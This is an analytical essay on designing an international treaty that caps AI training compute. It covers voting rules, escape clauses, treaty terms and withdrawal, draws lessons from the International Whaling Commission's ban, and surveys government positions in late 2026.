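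When fisheries scientists can't estimate how much fishing a stock can sustain, they sometimes base their recommendation on past catches that seem to have been sustainable, often using years of records. A compute panel could similarly start the cap at a level that developers had already reached without serious harm. But past training runs are a weaker guide than past catches, because training methods change while the fish stay roughly the same. With efficiency growing threefold a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would have 81 times the effective compute of a run of the same size in 2023, so the earlier run's safety would be little evidence that the later one was safe.

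## Would states join, and would they stay?

A voting rule binds only countries that have joined the treaty and haven't left. Under the combined rule, no government can keep a loose cap in place by refusing to agree, which should appeal to countries that fear a rival is about to overtake them. But a government that values its freedom of action may refuse to sign because it couldn't veto future cuts.

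The hardest test so far is the ban on commercial whaling, a strict default that has stayed in place despite forty years of attempts to loosen it. The countries that most wanted to hunt whales objected, used exemptions or left, and they kept hunting, although they now kill far fewer whales.

### A leader, a follower and everyone else

Suppose the cap starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold a year, while training efficiency grows threefold a year. The leading country has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Its closest follower has reached 10^25, and a third country has never gone above 10^23.

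The leading state gives up the most on the first day, because its largest training runs become illegal. Its stock of chips also gives it less of an advantage when everyone faces the same limit on each run. But it keeps its old model, and no new model can lawfully match it. The cap falls as fast as efficiency improves, so a run at the cap can only ever achieve what 10^25 FLOP would have achieved in the starting year, and the old model used ten times that much.

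The follower has a good reason to stay out of the treaty, because it could lawfully match the leader's old model after 2.1 years under a flat cap but never under the falling cap. A follower that expects to catch up will prefer a flat cap or no treaty, but one that expects the leader to pull further ahead might accept a tenfold gap that has stopped growing.

A leading state that is confident of its position has little reason to sign unless it fears an accident, in its own laboratories or someone else's. A nervous leader has more reason to sign, since a falling cap stops rivals from reaching its current level just by waiting for better methods. Either way, the leader has to trust the review body, where it would need seven allies out of fifteen members to stop an extra cut and nine to keep the cap where it is.

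The third country loses nothing for about four years, until the cap falls to 10^23 FLOP. It would be harmed by any catastrophe but has no influence over the countries that might cause one, so it would benefit from a seat on the review body. But if cost scales in proportion to compute, MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP implies that a run at the floor of 10^22 would cost around $10,000. Many universities could afford that, so the treaty would eventually restrict researchers even in countries with little or no AI industry.

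### A costly way out

Trade agreements usually let a country suspend its promises for a while without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, using a model of two identical countries that both gain from low tariffs, although each is tempted to raise its own. In the model, domestic pressure to break the deal changes unpredictably every year, and neither government can see how much the other faces.

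Without an escape clause, any breach ends the cooperation for good. A government therefore keeps its promise only if this year's gain from breaking it is smaller than

V = d / (1 − d) × (yearly benefit of cooperation),

where d is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If cooperation is worth 5 a year and d is 0.8, V is 20. A government that could gain 30 in one unusual year will break the deal.

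An escape clause lets the government break the rule for one year and come back if it pays a penalty. The next table shows what it would do if staying in were always worth 20.

| Gain from breaking the rule this year | No escape clause | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Complies | Escapes | Complies | Complies |
| 12 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes | Complies |
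| 30 | Leaves | Escapes | Escapes | Leaves |

The penalty of 10 keeps the country in the agreement in the worst year, but the agreement loses a year of compliance when the gain is 12. A penalty of 1 makes the agreement nearly worthless, and a penalty of 25 is too high for any country to pay. Rosendorff and Milner prove that, when domestic pressure is uncertain, an escape clause with a well-chosen penalty leaves both countries at least as well off as they would be without it.

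They also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach, because a way out lowers the stakes. Governments bargain harder over terms that will last, so a schedule that takes ten votes to stop could mean years of argument over the starting cap and the yearly cut.

The case for adding such a clause to a compute treaty is weaker than it looks. A year of higher tariffs does limited damage, and a trading partner can raise its own in reply, but a year outside a compute cap is long enough to train a model that nobody can withdraw. The SALT agreements on nuclear weapons, which are closer to this situation, had no escape clause of this kind. If members need some relief, briefly holding the cap steady for everyone would be safer than letting one country train what the others may not.

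### How long should the promise last?

Governments can also limit their risk by signing for a fixed term. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), models states that don't know how an agreement will divide its gains. They can try it, learn who benefits and renegotiate. This suits them when they are very unsure of the outcome and renegotiation is easy. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

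Much of the uncertainty about a compute cap is about how fast efficiency will grow. A mistake in the schedule can pass for measurement error after one year but is much harder to dismiss after three. A first term of about three years would therefore give members useful evidence before they renegotiate, whereas after a one-year term they would have little new to go on.

Short terms have another drawback, which economists call the hold-up problem. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, illustrates it with climate policy. A country that has invested in renewable energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will demand deeper cuts from it at the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest less. Limits agreed many years ahead avoid the problem, but nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now.

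Under a compute cap, the equivalent investment might be in specialised models that work well without large training runs. A country with such models would find it harder to argue for a hold. A published schedule gives that country some protection, but eight members can order extra cuts, which weakens it.

The hold-up problem may help to recruit members. Harstad explains that in simple models of environmental treaties, no more than three countries take part, because each would rather benefit from the others' restraint without joining. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) find that more countries join when the model also lets them invest in green technology and a treaty can't dictate those investments. A large group of members signs a long agreement, which avoids the hold-up problem. If one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short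 agreement and hope that it joins next time. The hold-up problem then leads members to invest less, so the country that stayed out gains less from their efforts. Under some conditions, countries in the model can reach the best outcome for the whole group.

Eichner shows that this result depends on how quickly green investments pay off. If countries have a cheap technology that works with little delay, they don't hold back on investment before negotiations, so the threat of a short agreement has little effect and few of them join. A compute treaty may be closer to this case, since developers can start using a better training method within months. Unlike wind farms, better training methods also help a country live with a low cap by making the cap less effective.

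These models assume identical countries, but a few countries own most AI chips. A treaty with only three members could be very effective if they owned most of the chips. Drafters could still borrow the models' idea of linking a treaty's length to its membership. The schedule might run for a year at a time until both the United States and China have joined, and for ten years after that.

Some governments may want to constrain their successors. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while they are in office. In their model, more countries sign treaties than in the standard one, especially if politics is unstable and polarised. A president who fears that a successor will race ahead on AI might sign a compute treaty, but the treaty would help only if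 the successor couldn't easily withdraw.

### Do states stick with the default?

People often keep whatever option applies if they do nothing. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues that states do too, and that how a treaty frames a choice affects their decisions more than rational-choice theory predicts.

The clearest evidence concerns the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. *Behavioral International Law and Economics* (2014) reports Galbraith's figures on how many states accept the court's jurisdiction under different kinds of treaty. When a treaty gives the court jurisdiction without mentioning that states may refuse it, 95% accept. When the treaty includes an explicit right to opt out, 80% accept. When the court has jurisdiction only over states that opt in, about 5% do. Hyvarinen notes in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*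 that only the Netherlands had opted in under the UN climate convention.

Framing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the opt-in clauses are in environmental treaties, and governments generally prefer to handle environmental disputes through reporting and expert committees rather than courts, so they might have refused the court's jurisdiction however the clauses were worded.

A cut to the compute cap would also get far more attention than a clause about a court. A finance minister who stands to lose a national champion won't overlook a cut just because it is the default. *Behavioral International Law and Economics* warns against treating states like laboratory subjects. Experienced decision-makers seem to be less averse to losses than most people, and the tendency to overvalue what one already has can disappear when people act for someone else.

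Cuts that bind every country unless it objects would probably win more acceptance than cuts that each country must approve. Whaling governments have worked with this kind of opt-out for decades. But even 80% acceptance might achieve little, because the largest training runs would continue if the other 20% of members owned most of the chips.

### The whaling ban

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a treaty from 1946. Each member has one vote, and changing the limits requires three quarters of the members voting, according to the Dutch government's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946). In 1982 the Commission voted to set every commercial limit at zero. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, and the change needed 24 votes to pass.

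The zero limits took effect with the 1985/86 season. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* required members to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 they were to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. But raising a limit also required three quarters of the votes, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes could now keep the ban in place.

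By the early 1990s, the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee had produced a cautious method for calculating how many whales whalers could safely take from each stock. The Commission endorsed the method in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota, and commercial catch limits have stayed at zero. Members couldn't agree on the inspections that should go with it, and many no longer wanted any commercial whaling, even if it was sustainable.

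In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban on commercial whaling no longer necessary. Changing the catch limits would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018, Japan proposed new limits for sustainable whaling and a committee to recommend them, IISD reported. Japan also wanted to let a simple majority change quotas, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* (2018). The Commission rejected the plan, and Japan left the following year.

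The latest attempt came in autumn 2026 at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling, with Palau and St Kitts and Nevis among the co-sponsors. The resolution was dropped on the last day, the journalist Kessler reported in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

### How the whalers got out

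Members of the International Whaling Commission don't have to follow a decision if they object to it within 90 days (Greenpeace, *International Whaling Commission*). Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban on commercial whaling, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| Country | How it avoided the ban | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objected in 1982 | It still hunts minke whales in the North Atlantic |
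| Iceland | Left in 1992 and returned about ten years later with a reservation, a statement that the ban would not apply to it | It resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |
| Japan | Objected, withdrew the objection, then used permits for scientific whaling | It left in 2019 and whales commercially as a non-member |

Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to bar Japanese boats from American fishing grounds, according to Statista. Japan then killed 17,637 whales under special permits between 1987 and 2019, so the threat changed the legal basis for its whaling but didn't stop it.

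Other members couldn't do much about Iceland either. Mexico declared, in an objection published by the Dutch government, that it would not regard Iceland as a party to the treaty, but Iceland still resumed whaling.

Even so, whaling fell sharply. In 1985/86, Japan killed 5,519 whales and the Soviet Union caught 3,028 minke whales in the Antarctic, according to the International Whaling Commission. Twenty years later, Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed 1,921, by WWF's count. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling, says these three countries have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, but that the ban saved several great whale species from extinction.

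The ban doesn't explain the whole decline in whaling, because whalers had already depleted many stocks and public opinion in many countries had turned against whaling. But it gave governments and campaigners a clear rule to defend, and even the countries that avoided it hunted on a much smaller scale.

A similar result could still be a failure for a compute cap, since a single illegal training run could produce a catastrophic model. A compute treaty that let members object to a cut within 90 days would give the largest exemption to the country most likely to use it.

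Unlike the combined rule, the whaling rule requires three quarters of the votes to tighten restrictions as well as to loosen them. In 2018, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed despite winning 39 votes to 25. The Maritime Executive reported that it fell one vote short at a later meeting, with 40 votes to 14. Under the combined rule, an ordinary majority would have been enough both times. Whaling countries would have faced new restrictions as well as the old ban, and might have left sooner.

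Departures can also make a strict rule harder to loosen. Suppose a treaty has fifteen members, and holding the compute cap steady takes the votes of two thirds of current members. Nine vote to hold it, one short of the ten needed. If three of the nine leave as a result, holding the cap now takes eight of the remaining twelve votes, but only six members still want it. Those six now have more reason to leave too. After several rounds of this, the treaty could have a strict cap but almost no members that would have exceeded it.

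### What could make the treaty easier to accept?

A leading AI power will probably worry less about the published schedule than about cuts it can't predict, since eight members could vote to lower the cap straight to the floor. The treaty could give the United States and China permanent seats and a veto over extra cuts, but not over scheduled ones. Each would then know the lowest cap it could face in any year without its consent.

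MIRI's draft gives the two governments broader vetoes, but its cap stays flat if they disagree, while the cap described here would keep falling. A veto could still slow the response to bad news, since either government could block a tightening meant to correct for efficiency growing faster than the schedule assumed. Allowing the veto still looks like the best option available, because a review body that neither government will join can't tighten the cap for the countries that matter most.

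Drafters could also let eight members, instead of ten, hold the cap steady for six months once every three years. If the cap falls threefold a year, one hold would leave it at most 1.7 times its scheduled level. Following Rosendorff and Milner, drafters should make the members that vote for a hold accept a burden in return, perhaps more inspections. The treaty would lose the simple rule that loosening always takes ten votes. If the cap doesn't return to its original path after each hold, three holds in nine years would leave it at five times its scheduled level.

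A fixed first term of three years would make it easier for a nervous government to sign. But if the whole treaty then expired, the limit of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would disappear overnight, and anyone who wanted to race would only have to wait. A safer treaty would continue by default and give each member one chance to leave, at the end of the third year. Developers would still plan around that date, and the departure of one large member could end the treaty in practice.

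A long notice period for withdrawal makes leaving harder and therefore joining riskier. Almost any treaty will need some way out, and Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes exit clauses as pervasive. But if the cap and inspections still applied during a year's notice, a country couldn't lawfully announce its withdrawal and start a huge training run the next day. The other members would have time to persuade it to stay or to prepare.

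If a country discovered that a rival was cheating, the same notice period would require it to obey the cap for another year while the rival did not. The treaty could shorten the notice period after a proven violation, but governments would argue over the proof, as they did over who could validly restore sanctions on Iran. And no court could make a great power observe the notice period.

Sharing the benefits of AI is the most direct answer to the follower's complaint that a falling cap preserves the leader's advantage. The leader could offer members access to its existing models, help with safety research, or a share of the income. Environmental treaties that provide assistance attract more participants, and monitoring provisions don't seem to deter countries from joining. The leader would give up money and some of its lead. Handing over the models themselves would also be risky, because members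 could copy them or train them further. Access through a service the leader runs is safer, but the follower would then depend on a rival that could cut off its access.

A higher starting cap would meet less political resistance. *Behavioral International Law and Economics* notes that it is easier to stop a state from taking something new than to make it give up something it has. Harstad finds that more modest commitments can also attract more countries to climate agreements. If the cap began at 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs have probably only just passed, developers would lose little at first. The cap would fall to 10^25 about two years later, but in the meantime someone might train the model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

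The treaty with the most willing signatories won't necessarily last longest. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) argues that treaties adopted with overwhelming consensus have often been fragile, while those that followed intense disagreement have often been durable. The whaling ban passed with one vote more than it needed and is still in force, although some members have left.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

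No major power had offered anything close to a binding cap by early December 2026. The United States relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump in September. When Dario Amodei proposed binding American rules in November, presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

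China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, but that is a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit it couldn't veto. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies supported in November 2026. Even the signatories promised little that would constrain them. The text calls for outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

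Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Countries could use that framework to negotiate a cap, but a first agreement would more plausibly cover inspections and a register of chips. Any cap would need both, and governments would give up less by accepting them than by accepting a schedule of cuts.

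Independent oversight may be an obstacle for China. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". Critics reply that regulators in a one-party state answer to the political leadership and can't enforce a rule against its wishes. Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

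This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on each country to police itself, but less so for one with foreign inspectors. China already lets international nuclear inspectors work alongside its own agencies, which operate within ministries under Party leadership. A compute treaty could require the same access and technical competence without requiring political independence. Its drafters should also assume that China's member of the review body will vote as Beijing instructs, and that some other members will vote as their governments instruct.

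China's reasons to stay could weaken over time. While it depends on foreign chips, losing access to them would be a heavy penalty for leaving. That penalty would shrink as its own chip production improves, while the falling cap would forbid more of what its developers want to do. The United States already has less to fear from a chip embargo. Both countries would need a reason to stay that still matters in the fifth year, such as being able to keep inspecting each other's data centres.
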